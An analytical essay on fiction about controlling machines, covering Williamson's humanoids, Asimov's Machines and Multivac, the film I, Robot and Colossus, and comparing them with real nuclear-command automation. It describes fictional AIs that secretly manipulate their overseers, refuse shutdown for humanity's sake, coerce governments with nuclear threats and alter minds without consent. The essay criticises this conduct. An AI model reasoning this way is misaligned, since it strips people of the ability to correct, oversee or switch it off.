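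### The atomic bomb and the crib

Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that the shadow of the atomic bomb had just fallen over science fiction, and that he wrote the story from a feeling that well-meant inventions might turn out disastrously. Sledge makes two such inventions: the physics that made new weapons possible, and the humanoids, his remedy for those weapons. Williamson took the idea for the robots from an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, heat and radiation far better than he could. In his notes, he wrote that the perfect machine would prove to be "perfectly destructive".

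Much later, he noticed a more personal source. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where scorpions crawled on the mud floor and his mother feared that a mountain lion or a kidnapper might take him. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it too long. He understood her good intentions and could not hate people he loved, but he believed the experience had given him a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

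Williamson complained that his mother kept him in the crib too long, which suggests a difference between the humanoids and good parents. Good parents protect a small child so that he can grow up and manage without them. The humanoids have no plan to stop protecting people, and the people in their care become less able to manage on their own.

McCaffery suggests that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constrictive, even a seat belt, and Williamson agrees. That stretches the comparison too far, because a seat belt law deals with one risk and leaves the driver at the wheel, and a legislature can repeal it. Williamson's comment to Tibbetts in *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview, fits the story better. He called the humanoids a metaphor for a society that, driven by technology, increasingly limits individual freedom.

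The Libertarian Futurist Society put the story in its Hall of Fame in 2018, but Williamson had told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. He had also said that his pessimism about human nature placed him closer to Hobbes than to Rousseau. Even so, he thought people had become too gloomy about technology.

### The sequel and its disputed ending

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had no part in planning "With Folded Hands", but after accepting it he wanted a sequel. He was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments at Duke University on telepathy and similar powers, and suggested that Williamson look into them. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half persuaded for a few days. The sequel ran as a serial in 1948 and came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949.

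Its hero, Clay Forester, is a physicist working on a rhodomagnetic bomb when the humanoids arrive. After his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that leaves her content and takes away most of her mind. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers and tries to reach the brain on Wing IV and change the Prime Directive. The rebels lose, although McCaffery, in a question to Williamson, assumes that their powers defeat the humanoids. The humanoids' inventor, now called Mansfield, explains to Forester why the machines are good for humanity. Forester is not convinced, so the humanoids treat his mind against his will. He wakes up thirty years later and sees no reason to resist.

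Some readers believe Forester has come to terms with the humanoids. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the original story, and parts of the plot support this view. Forester discovers his new powers do not work for destructive or hateful purposes, which suggests that something was wrong with his rebellion. His former clerk, Frank Ironsmith, sides with the humanoids and helps them build a new brain. The humanoids also restore the mind of Forester's wife, who leaves him for Ironsmith.

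The order of events makes it more likely that the humanoids have remade Forester. He hears the best arguments for them from Mansfield while he can still judge those arguments, and he rejects them. He changes his view only after the humanoids have worked on his mind. The rebels' leader, who now shares his enthusiasm, has had the same treatment.

Williamson told McCaffery that he had intended a tragic ending, seen through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. The humanoids were to gain psychic powers and use them to complete the brainwashing. But he admitted that the ending was ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and that no two of about fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way. The confusion arises partly because the story is told through Forester, who would sound equally sincere whether he had been persuaded or altered. Williamson was less critical of the ending when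 he spoke to Tibbetts, saying that ambiguity is "not really bad". He tried an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

### Whether happy people can be wrong about their happiness

The humanoids have a good case because they end war, crime and want, and the people they rescue already faced danger or had limited freedom. The inhabitants of Wing IV had nearly wiped themselves out, and Forester's government was preparing to use the same kind of weapon against its neighbours. Even Underhill, in peaceful Two Rivers, had given up his dream of building power plants to run a failing business for his wife's family. Someone who expects a nuclear war may reasonably prefer supervision. Williamson acknowledged this bargain when he told Tibbetts that the humanoids remove the threat of interplanetary war but bring complete mental and physical stagnation.

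The robots' defenders could add that people under their care are happy. Happiness is usually good evidence that a person's life is going well, because people whose lives go badly tend to be unhappy. Suppose half of all people have good lives, and nine in ten of them say they are content, compared with three in ten of the others. If someone says he is content, the chance that he has a good life is then 75%. If an operation makes everyone say so, the chance remains 50%. Fear of the operation can similarly lead people who haven't had it to say they are happy, as Underhill insists he is in the car.

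A hedonist, who thinks that only happiness is good in itself, would object that happiness doesn't have to be evidence of anything else. Sledge would then be better off after his operation, provided that he really feels happy. But a hedonist would also have to approve of operating on everyone, including people who are already fairly happy, if surgery made them slightly happier. Many people who find the humanoids' peace attractive would reject that.

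A better defence compares the humanoids' surgery to ordinary medicine. Doctors who treat depression also change how patients feel, and they take a patient's later gratitude as a sign that the treatment worked. But such a patient has usually asked for help and can compare her life before and after treatment. Sledge never agreed to his operation, and he cannot make that comparison because he does not remember his earlier life. Treatment for depression also lets a patient respond again to good and bad events, while the humanoids' surgery makes people content whatever happens to them.

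## Asimov's Machines: computers that run the world economy

Every robot in Isaac Asimov's stories has three laws built into its brain. The First Law forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. A robot will therefore walk into a furnace if its owner orders it to, because obedience outranks survival, but it will refuse an order to push a man in.

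In most of the stories in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the Three Laws of Robotics govern how one robot acts toward the few people near it. In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", they govern four computers that plan the whole Earth's economy.

### Small faults in a perfect economy

By 2052, four Regions have replaced the nations, and each has a Machine that directs its production. People built the Machines because an economy full of robots had become too complicated to manage without them. Unemployment and famine have disappeared. The Machines have no police, but owners follow their directions because the directions work. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes the Machines have ended war. He recalls that Europe once fought over whether it would be Catholic or Protestant, and that no war settled the question, which eventually faded. Once atomic weapons existed, the world could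 not safely wait for the next such dispute to fade.

Byerley is worried because the economy has begun to show small faults. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a plant at Tientsin that grows yeast for food has laid off workers. None of these faults matters much by itself, since the extra steel would cover only a few days of world demand, but nobody can explain them. When Byerley gives a Machine the steel figures and asks what went wrong, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." The research director at U.S. Robots says that the Machines cannot make errors and that no human could check their work, because engineers used each brain to design a more complicated one, ten times in a row.

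He visits the officials who run the Regions. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin calls his own job a sinecure and mentions Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant. The Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning Vrasayana, who lost his business and now works for the rival as an engineer. In the Tropic Region, Lincoln Ngoma blames the canal's delay on a cave-in that happened while Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge. Villafranca swore he had followed the Machine's figures, but when investigators reran his data, the Machine gave a different answer. He quit after his employers offered him a lower post. In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska suspects that Consolidated Cinnabar, which runs the Almaden mines, never consulted the Machine.

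Byerley finds that Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are deliberately disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make all applicants for such posts swear that they are not members, although he admits that this would restrict some civil liberties.

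### Calvin's argument

Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist nearly seventy years old, tells him that the ban will fail and that he has the case backwards. Disobedience, she says, cannot upset the plan, because the Machines allow for it. If a manager reliably makes 10% more steel than the Machine orders, a Machine that wants 100 tons will order about 91. The rest of her reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Machines make no errors, and nobody can feed them false data or defeat them by disobeying.
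2. They work for all humanity, so the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm.
3. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of it would be the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, for humanity's sake.
5. The recent faults have damaged the careers of people who want to get rid of the Machines.
6. The Machines therefore caused the faults on purpose, to remove these people from influence while hurting them as little as possible.

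If Calvin is right, the Machines treat their opponents more gently than Byerley would. Vrasayana still earns a living, nobody died in the cave-in, and no one has to swear an oath. People who expect human governments to purge dissenters may prefer a ruler that only demotes them.

Her premise that the Machines make no errors is weak. It comes from the manufacturer, who cannot check it, and Asimov supplies counterexamples. Ngoma remembers a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby, which nobody had thought to tell the Machine. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, says that cotton buyers grade a bale by feel and cannot explain how, so the Machine has no data on how they do it. He also claims that the Machine would reject a false figure that did not fit the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. But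 a Machine that did this would also reject a true report of something unprecedented.

Calvin has not ruled out sabotage either. By her own account, the Machine uses an act of disobedience as data for the next problem, so it cannot correct for a manager who disobeys for the first time.

The pattern of victims is Calvin's best evidence, but nobody has checked how often it would arise by chance. The Society recruits factory heads and directors of industry. If one executive in twenty belonged, a board of ten would include at least one member about 40% of the time, so a single member at Consolidated Cinnabar proves little. Five at World Steel would be harder to explain by chance. However, neither Byerley nor Calvin counts the members whose businesses are thriving, and neither connects any member with the layoffs at Tientsin, which were among the faults that first worried Byerley.

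A more serious problem is that Calvin treats each fault as proof of design. The smooth running of the economy was first taken to show that the Machines were perfect, and now its faults are taken to show the same thing. If an opponent fails, Calvin concludes that the Machines removed him, and if he prospers, that they judged him harmless. When a Machine declines to explain itself, she assumes it is being kind. If no failure can count against the Machines, no success can count in their favour either. Supporters of human leaders argue in the same way when they call every blunder part of a deeper plan.

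Calvin's one testable prediction is that Byerley's ban would constantly run into trouble. But a faulty or selfish Machine that controlled the economy could obstruct the ban just as well. Byerley could therefore use the ban to test the Machines' power but not their goodwill.

A sealed record of the answer Villafranca first received would let Byerley test Calvin's explanation of the canal. If it matched the later answer, Villafranca made the mistake himself and Calvin is wrong. If it differed, the Machine gave him bad figures for a cut that then collapsed. Byerley would still have to find out whether the Machine malfunctioned or lied, but he would have something to investigate. Calvin instead tells him that people must go on guessing.

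### From "a human being" to "humanity"

Calvin says that because the Machines work for everyone, the First Law now forbids them to harm humanity or, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." This changes the law, and the change does not follow from her premise. A doctor employed by a whole city still may not poison one patient for the city's benefit. A robot could not ruin Vrasayana under the original law, however many people gained.

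The new wording also changes the ranking of the laws. Self-preservation comes last among the original three, so that people can order a robot to its destruction. Calvin argues that humanity needs the Machines, so the First Law requires them to protect themselves, even if that means disobeying orders. If the governments of all four Regions ordered the Machines to shut down, the Machines would have a duty to refuse, which makes their power permanent even though nobody voted for that.

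It also gives the Machines a stake in any dispute about whether to keep them. They may be impartial between Shanghai and Ottawa, but Calvin has them deciding this dispute in their own favour. She would answer that they do so only for humanity's sake, which is also the reason human rulers usually give for staying in office.

Harm to humanity is much harder to recognise than harm to a person. Calvin admits that nobody knows what humanity's ultimate good requires. It might be a pastoral life with fewer people, complete anarchy, or a society divided into castes. She trusts the Machines to know, and to bring it about. Formally they run only the economy, but on her view they could change any part of how people live.

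Asimov later formalized this change in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robots R. Daneel Olivaw and R. Giskard Reventlov adopt a Zeroth Law that puts protecting humanity above protecting any individual human. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (Reger, 2025) describes how they apply it when Spacers, colonists from other planets, plot to make the Earth's surface radioactive. The robots let it happen because the slow poisoning will push Earth's people to settle the galaxy. Giskard cannot be sure that he has done good, and the doubt destroys his brain. Calvin had insisted that the Machines could do no more than minimal harm to anyone, and a few men lost their positions because of them. Thirty-five years later, Asimov had robots use much the same reasoning to justify the loss of humanity's home planet.

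The meaning of "human being" can also shift. Reger points to "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which two robots conclude that they deserve to be called "human" more than people do because they are more rational. The laws, with their wording unchanged, would then require robots to protect and obey each other, and the robots' makers would have lost control.

### Ruling in secret

Calvin thinks that the Machines hide what they are doing because the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. People might also fight changes that were good for them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted a version of this reasoning. His *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) allows that an act could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and adds that people had better keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Immanuel Kant had argued the opposite in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held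 that a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive their knowing about it.

Villafranca's case favours Kant. If Calvin is right, Villafranca told the truth about the Machine's first answer, and his employers disbelieved him because everyone assumes that the Machine doesn't make such mistakes. Ngoma dismisses the Society as harmless crackpots. If people cannot find out what a ruler is doing, they cannot tell it when it has misjudged them. A ruler that discredits the witnesses also loses a source of information about its own errors.

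Byerley objects that if Calvin is right, then the Society is also right that people have lost their say in their future. She replies that they never had one, because they were always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. Byerley's own account of history supports her, since in it nobody ever decided to end the great conflicts of the past. But the Machines, unlike the weather, ruin people who complain about them. People can also study the weather and build better roofs, whereas the Machines would anticipate and prevent any attempt to escape their control.

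Byerley, who raises these objections, may himself be a robot. LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict Summary & Analysis* notes that this rumour began in an earlier story and has never been settled. The Federation's highest official may therefore obey the same First Law as the Machines he is investigating.

### Asimov's doubts about Multivac

Asimov wrote less hopefully about Multivac, a giant computer whose powers vary across many of his later stories. In "Franchise" (1955), which Asimov reprinted in *Robot Dreams*, Multivac has replaced the American election. It picks the most representative citizen, asks him questions and works out from his answers how everyone would have voted. For 2008 it chooses Norman Muller, a shop clerk in Bloomington, Indiana. Technicians record his pulse, sweat and brain waves for nearly three hours, and the only question he remembers is about the price of eggs. He has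 to sign a promise never to reveal what happened.

Voters lost their power gradually, without anyone seizing it. Muller's father-in-law, Matthew, explains that computers first predicted results from early returns to save people a long night of counting, then needed fewer and fewer votes, and finally needed only one. He misses making a choice that nobody could calculate, and says he might want to vote "cockeyed just for the pleasure of it".

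In this story, officials admit that Multivac makes mistakes. It once selected a voter who died of a stroke two hours before anyone could notify him. But when an administration turns out badly, the public blames the voter. People still curse Humphrey MacComber, a truck farmer who never asked to be chosen, for the government of 1988. A scapegoat can protect a machine's reputation as effectively as Calvin's reasoning does. Muller dreads the responsibility, yet he goes home proud of having exercised the nation's "free, untrammeled franchise". Sims notices that Asimov's last sentence calls it "its" franchise, and takes "its" to mean the computer's. The word could also refer to the "Electronic Democracy" mentioned just before, but on either reading the citizens themselves did not vote.

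Asimov gave Multivac a much larger role in *All the Troubles of the World* (1958). It runs the economy and predicts each day's crimes from files on four billion people. Once they turn eighteen, people must report their most secret thoughts to it. Murder has almost vanished. In return for their privacy, people may bring Multivac any personal problem and get the best available answer.

One morning, Multivac lists a crime so serious that two officials hide it from their chairman. They put the suspect, Joseph Manners, under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability of the crime rises from 12.3% to 17.3%. They arrest him, although the law forbids arresting a man who has done nothing, and the probability rises to 22.4%. His son Ben asks Multivac how to help him, and it gives the boy instructions that would destroy it. Multivac planned the whole sequence, using its own forecasts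 to make the officials act. When they ask what it wants for itself, it prints "I want to die," which TV Tropes singles out as the story's shock line.

Here Multivac, like Calvin's Machines, controls people through the information it gives them. The officials trust it so completely that they respond to each rise in the forecast with more force, not realizing that their force is causing the rise. Calvin had deduced that a computer responsible for humanity would protect itself first. Multivac has that responsibility, but it is worn out by everyone's problems and tries to end its own existence, regardless of what that would do to the people who depend on it.

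In Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac*, published in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 1975 and reprinted in *Creative Computing* in 1976, a human being finally succeeds in shutting Multivac down. Catastrophes have left five million people on Earth, and Multivac keeps them in comfort with the help of millions of robots. People may choose their work as long as it does not reduce human happiness. Ronald Bakst designs mathematical games. His former companion, Noreen, belongs to a self-appointed Congress of fourteen that wants people to run the farms and factories themselves. When Bakst reminds her that they live long, secure and happy lives, she answers that those lives are worthless.

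Bakst testifies against a rebel to win Multivac's trust. He then distracts it with a problem about breeding more contented human beings and pulls apart a joint at the one point where damage would spread through the whole network. Multivac burns out and nobody can rebuild it. The fourteen stare at him in silence until he asks, "Isn't that what you want?"

People can thus regain power over Multivac, but only through years of deceit and only all at once. They cannot try running one factory first and hand it back if they fail. Bakst never asked the other five million people, and even the Congress seems less sure of its wish once it is granted. The story ends before anyone discovers whether Noreen was right that people could manage without Multivac.

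### The film's violent coup

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) takes little from the book except names, the Three Laws and Calvin's inference. In Chicago in 2035, a central computer called VIKI can control the latest household robots. It reasons that the laws require it to protect humanity and that, because people wage war and poison the Earth, it must protect them from themselves. The robots order everyone indoors and attack those who resist. VIKI accepts some deaths as necessary for humanity's survival.

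The film's hero, Detective Del Spooner, has distrusted robots since one pulled him from a sinking car and left a girl to drown because his chance of survival was higher. He destroys VIKI with the help of Sonny, a robot who can choose to disobey the laws and finds VIKI's plan heartless. Calvin, who welcomed the Machines' rule in the book, also helps.

The violence makes the inference easy to reject, but Asimov's Machines use no violence. Viewers see robots beating people in the street and conclude that VIKI has gone wrong. They don't have to ask whether it would have been acceptable for VIKI to rule through demotions and late canals, as the Machines do. A coup shows everyone who the enemy is, so Spooner knows what to destroy. A computer that controlled the economy would not need a coup, and Byerley cannot even establish that anybody has taken power.

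Asimov's story is harder to argue against because its Machines bring peace and plenty, and almost nobody notices what people lose in return. Anyone who objects to the Machines must explain why secret and permanent rule is wrong even when it goes well.

### Utopia or warning

Many readers think Asimov had no such objection. Sims calls him ultimately in favour of robot leadership, and blames him for trading representation and accountability for peace. Reger reads "The Evitable Conflict" as an early case for central government, written when the United Nations was new. Asimov's other writing supports this. In a 1987 editorial, he said that somebody was going to govern him, either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and that he would vote for the bureaucrat. The comparison with the Machines is limited, though, because a voter can change his mind about a bureaucrat at the next election.

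Recent commentators have been more inclined to leave the matter open. In March 2026, Deseret News retold the story and said that Asimov leaves readers to decide whether the Machines' control is wonderful, as Calvin calls it, or horrible, as Byerley does. It also suggested that people now trust smart toasters and AI therapists because these seem to be under their control. The story's officials also feel in control. Ngoma calls the Machine a convenience and Mackenzie calls it a tool, but both follow its instructions. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* treats "Franchise" as a forecast of real politics, though its author remembers never quite knowing what to make of Asimov.

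"The Evitable Conflict" leans towards utopia, since Calvin knows more than anyone else in it and Byerley has no answer to her. But the story is less clearly utopian than some readers suggest. Sims quotes her as exclaiming "How wonderful!" at the end, when she actually says "Perhaps how wonderful!" to Byerley.

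## Colossus: a defence computer that takes command

In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer and former naval officer D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer control of its whole nuclear arsenal so that no frightened or angry person can misuse it. The computer then uses the missiles to make the government obey it. Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), follows the same plot. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, need no weapons because people follow their directions willingly.

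### From the switch-on to world control

Charles Forbin, the chief designer of Colossus, seals the computer inside the Rocky Mountains with its own power supply. Colossus studies intelligence reports, decides whether an attack is coming and launches the missiles itself. In the film, the President assures the world that the machine has "no emotions, knows no fear, no hate, no envy", a line quoted in The Dissolve's *Part Eight*. In the novel, Forbin doubts that anyone should give a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden and dismisses his concerns.

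Colossus soon reports that another system exists. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, and the two machines ask to be linked. Both governments agree, and the film's President hopes to learn what Guardian can do. The machines start with simple multiplication and move on to mathematics that nobody can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country.

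The leaders restore the link. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles, though the explosions kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Washington tells the press that a test missile went off course, and Moscow blames a meteorite.

The machines order Soviet agents to kill Guardian's designer, and Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He persuades it to leave him alone at night with a colleague, Cleo Markham, by pretending that she is his mistress. Through her he stays in touch with the resistance, whose technicians secretly disable warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus discovers the sabotage. In the film, it detonates two warheads in their silos, one in each country. In the novel, it sets off a warhead that technicians have tampered with and fires a Soviet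 missile at Los Angeles.

Colossus then orders a larger computer complex built, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel, and expels the island's inhabitants. When it predicts that Forbin will come to love it, he answers "Never!" The novel adds a last, less certain "Never?"

### Why the makers cannot switch it off

The President wants every enemy to believe that an attack on America will bring a nuclear reply. Forbin designed the computer so that no enemy can prevent that reply by bombing the machine, cutting its power, bribing its operators or scaring the President into calling it off. The commitment argument for the robot Gort applies here too, since a threat is easier to believe when nobody can withdraw it. But the same defences also keep out Forbin himself.

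People can't remove Colossus, and they also have to obey it because its nuclear threats are credible. Nuclear blackmail is usually hard to believe because the victim or its allies can strike back. But Colossus has no cities to lose, and after it joins with Guardian it controls both arsenals. This ends the balance of terror, since no other power can threaten it with a comparable reply.

Colossus also starts with small demands. Suppose a government counts the harm of obeying one order as 1 and the harm of losing a city as 1,000. Obeying then does less expected harm whenever the government thinks the chance that Colossus will fire is above one in a thousand. After Colossus has fired its first missiles, nobody would put the chance that low. Each order may be worth obeying on this calculation, even though the government would have fought to prevent the whole series.

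Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds the film's machine believable, with the major exception that its engineers would make it impossible to unplug. The objection is fair, because engineers could, for example, let the computer's authority to fire expire each month unless officials in several places renewed it. An enemy could not exploit this during a half-hour attack. However, Colossus fires soon after humans first refuse it, so it could use a month's authority to extort the next renewal. A safer design would give Colossus no control over the launch mechanism, but it would give up the automatic reply that the President wanted.

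### From preventing war to running the world

The President presents Colossus as a defence system for the United States and its allies. Colossus describes its purpose more broadly, saying in a film line quoted by Strange Horizons that its makers built it "to prevent war" and that it has attained this objective. *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a review on a University of Sydney website, sums up the instruction as the prevention of war, "PERIOD". Nobody told the machine which means it could use or where its responsibility ended.

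Colossus expands its authority in steps that are each easy to defend. Either superpower can start a war, so the machine needs control of both arsenals. Other countries can start one too, so it aims the missiles at them. Its designers might disable it, and it cannot prevent wars if switched off, so it watches Forbin and kills people who conspire against it. Hunger and overpopulation can also lead to war, which gives it a reason to manage farming and births.

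Williamson's humanoids intrude on private life because they guard against harm, and almost anything can cause harm. Colossus has the much narrower aim of preventing war, but it takes control of more and more in order to achieve it. An even narrower aim might not have stopped this, since even a computer told only to shoot down incoming missiles would do that job better if nobody could turn it off. Calvin drew the same conclusion about Asimov's Machines, but they had no warheads to enforce it.

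The Dissolve is partly right to say that Colossus cannot tell the spirit of its mission from the letter. The Americans wanted peace for the sake of their way of life, but they left their way of life out of the mission because it seemed too obvious to mention. Yet Colossus is not strictly literal either. It destroys a town with a nuclear missile and still claims to have prevented war, which is true only if its own attack doesn't count as war. Forbin would have needed to define "war" and list what the machine must never do in pursuit of its aim, such as threaten its own country. Wiener had recommended fixed constraints of this kind for chess machines.

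### The offer in the closing broadcast

In the film, the joined machines address every country as "the voice of world control". According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, they offer "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". They promise that people who obey will live, and that famine, overpopulation and disease will end under their absolute authority. They admit that people will complain about losing their freedom, but call freedom an illusion and say that people will lose only their pride. They also say that being dominated by a machine is better for people than being dominated by other people.

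Colossus carries out every threat it makes, and its mathematics suggests that it could solve problems that people cannot. Sargent and his screenwriter, James Bridges, could easily have made its offer a lie by showing the machine breaking a promise or giving it a wish to be rid of humanity. The human governments look worse than the plot requires. They built the missiles, spied on each other and lied to their own citizens about a destroyed town. A viewer in 1970 had lived for two decades with two nuclear powers and had no guarantee that they would keep the peace. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* complained that the script lacked an effective ending, but a clear defeat for the machine would have spared the audience from judging its offer.

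Still, parts of the speech are weak. If freedom were an illusion, Colossus would have no free choices to prevent and so no need to threaten anyone. The speech claims that only pride is at stake, but Colossus evicts islanders and executes programmers. Human domination is also not always as bad as the speech implies. Human rulers grow old, quarrel with their allies and need other people to carry out their orders, all of which give their subjects a chance to resist. Colossus also needs people to carry out its orders, but it can destroy any city that refuses.

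Sci-fi Interfaces concludes that Colossus is obviously not a good AI, though "maybe necessary" if circumstances are demonstrably dire. That case depends heavily on whether the danger can be demonstrated. Colossus justifies killing thousands by claiming that millions would otherwise have died later, but nobody can check this because the war it says it prevented never happened. The world of the film had avoided nuclear war before Colossus was switched on. That might have been luck, but the machines cause all the deaths from nuclear weapons in the story.

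### The price of getting rid of it

Jones continued the story in two sequels. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, the computer's prediction has partly come true, since a sect now worships it. Forbin has married Cleo, who belongs to a secret resistance. The rebels cannot beat Colossus on their own, but they disable it using a method offered in a radio message from Mars.

*Colossus and the Crab* (1977) reveals that the Martians helped the rebels disable Colossus because it stood in their way. They want half of the Earth's oxygen, and taking it will kill nearly a quarter of the human population. The rebels knew Colossus's aims but had accepted the Martians as allies without asking about theirs, and they learned what Colossus had protected them from only after it was gone.

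A defender of Colossus could take this as proof that humanity needed it, but Colossus had made humanity helpless by taking over every major weapon and punishing anyone who organised without permission. People who had kept some defences of their own would have been better able to refuse the Martians. The Martians are a plot device, so they are little evidence of what usually follows a machine's fall. A more general problem is that only another all-powerful ruler may be strong enough to remove the first. Asimov's Multivac is an exception, since Ronald Bakst destroys it without outside help.

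### Early warning, SAGE and the closed world

Jones was exaggerating a real trend. In 1958, the United States began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers for air defence. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into a single picture of the sky. Operators used light guns to pick out aircraft on their screens and chose which ones to intercept. The computers could send steering instructions to a fighter's autopilot, but people still decided whether to attack, as the word "semi-automatic" implies. Ballistic missiles soon made SAGE look dated and cut the available warning from hours to minutes.

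In *The Closed World*, the historian Paul Edwards (1996) gives SAGE a whole chapter and treats films such as *Colossus* as part of the same history. He takes his title from the Shakespeare critic Sherman Hawkins, who used "closed world" for plays set in a walled city or a castle, where all the action centres on breaking in or getting out. In the opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, Edwards argues that Cold War Americans came to see the whole globe this way, with every local quarrel as part of a single struggle. Computers supported this view in practice, by making central control possible on a huge scale, and as metaphors, by encouraging people to think of world politics as a system that someone could manage. In his account, a nuclear war would be too fast and too large to leave people time to decide, so the armed forces came to rely on plans made in advance.

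On this reading, Colossus acts on its makers' view of the world. They already thought of the globe as one system that needed central control, and the machine objects only to their dividing it in two. Edwards's argument is about culture, so it cannot show that automation was bound to go further, but it helps explain why audiences would have found it plausible that a President would hand over his missiles.

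Edwards's best evidence against the President's confidence comes from Vietnam. From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, which scattered thousands of sensors, some disguised as twigs or animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When the sensors picked up engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, computers in Thailand worked out where the target was heading and guided jets to the spot, and could also release the bombs. The operation cost about $1 billion a year, and officials claimed it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A Senate subcommittee found that the number claimed for the previous year was far higher than the number of trucks the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to attract the bombs with recorded truck noises and bags of urine. Perhaps the least realistic thing about Colossus is that it never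 makes such a mistake.

Nuclear warning systems have made mistakes of this sort. In 1979, a training tape caused computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, to show a Soviet missile attack. Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book says the world was four minutes from nuclear war. That is probably too dramatic, since officers checked other sensors, which showed no missiles. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more.

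Simple arithmetic supports this kind of doubt. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system that detects every attack also gives a false alarm once in ten years, or about one day in 3,650. An alarm is then about 274 times as likely to be false as real. A machine that launched on the alarm alone would almost certainly start a war by mistake. A better machine could make the same calculation and wait for other evidence, as Petrov did, so the example is a stronger argument against crude automation than against every possible computer. But its makers would have to estimate the chance of an attack, and nobody has the data for that.

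### Perimeter and the appeal of an automatic threat

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system somewhat like Colossus. It was meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator under certain conditions, so by that account a person still made the final decision. Perimeter was also meant for use after the leaders' deaths, whereas Colossus replaces them while they are alive.

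Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could also use such a system for aggression. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervened. Some read that Russian leaders would decide on the strike, and others read that an automated system would carry it out.

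Fakti.bg reports that members of the public who read about the automated system were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The members of parliament were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants kept their position in either case, and answering a survey is very different from facing a real ultimatum. Still, the experiment supports the reasoning of Colossus's makers, because automation did make the threat more convincing. It also suggests an incentive that the film leaves out, since a government could claim to have such a system without building one and gain some of the advantage from its rivals' uncertainty.

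### What governments have promised

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping endorsed the narrower principle that humans should retain control over the decision itself. Both are political statements, and neither created a treaty or a means of inspection.

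Broader agreement has been harder to reach. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a report from the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru that should be read with caution, says that the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 in December 2025. The resolution calls for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. The report also says that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch, though AI already has supporting roles such as modelling conflicts and protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattack. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it adds that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control around the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026.

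Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. The research centre still thinks agreement may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI.

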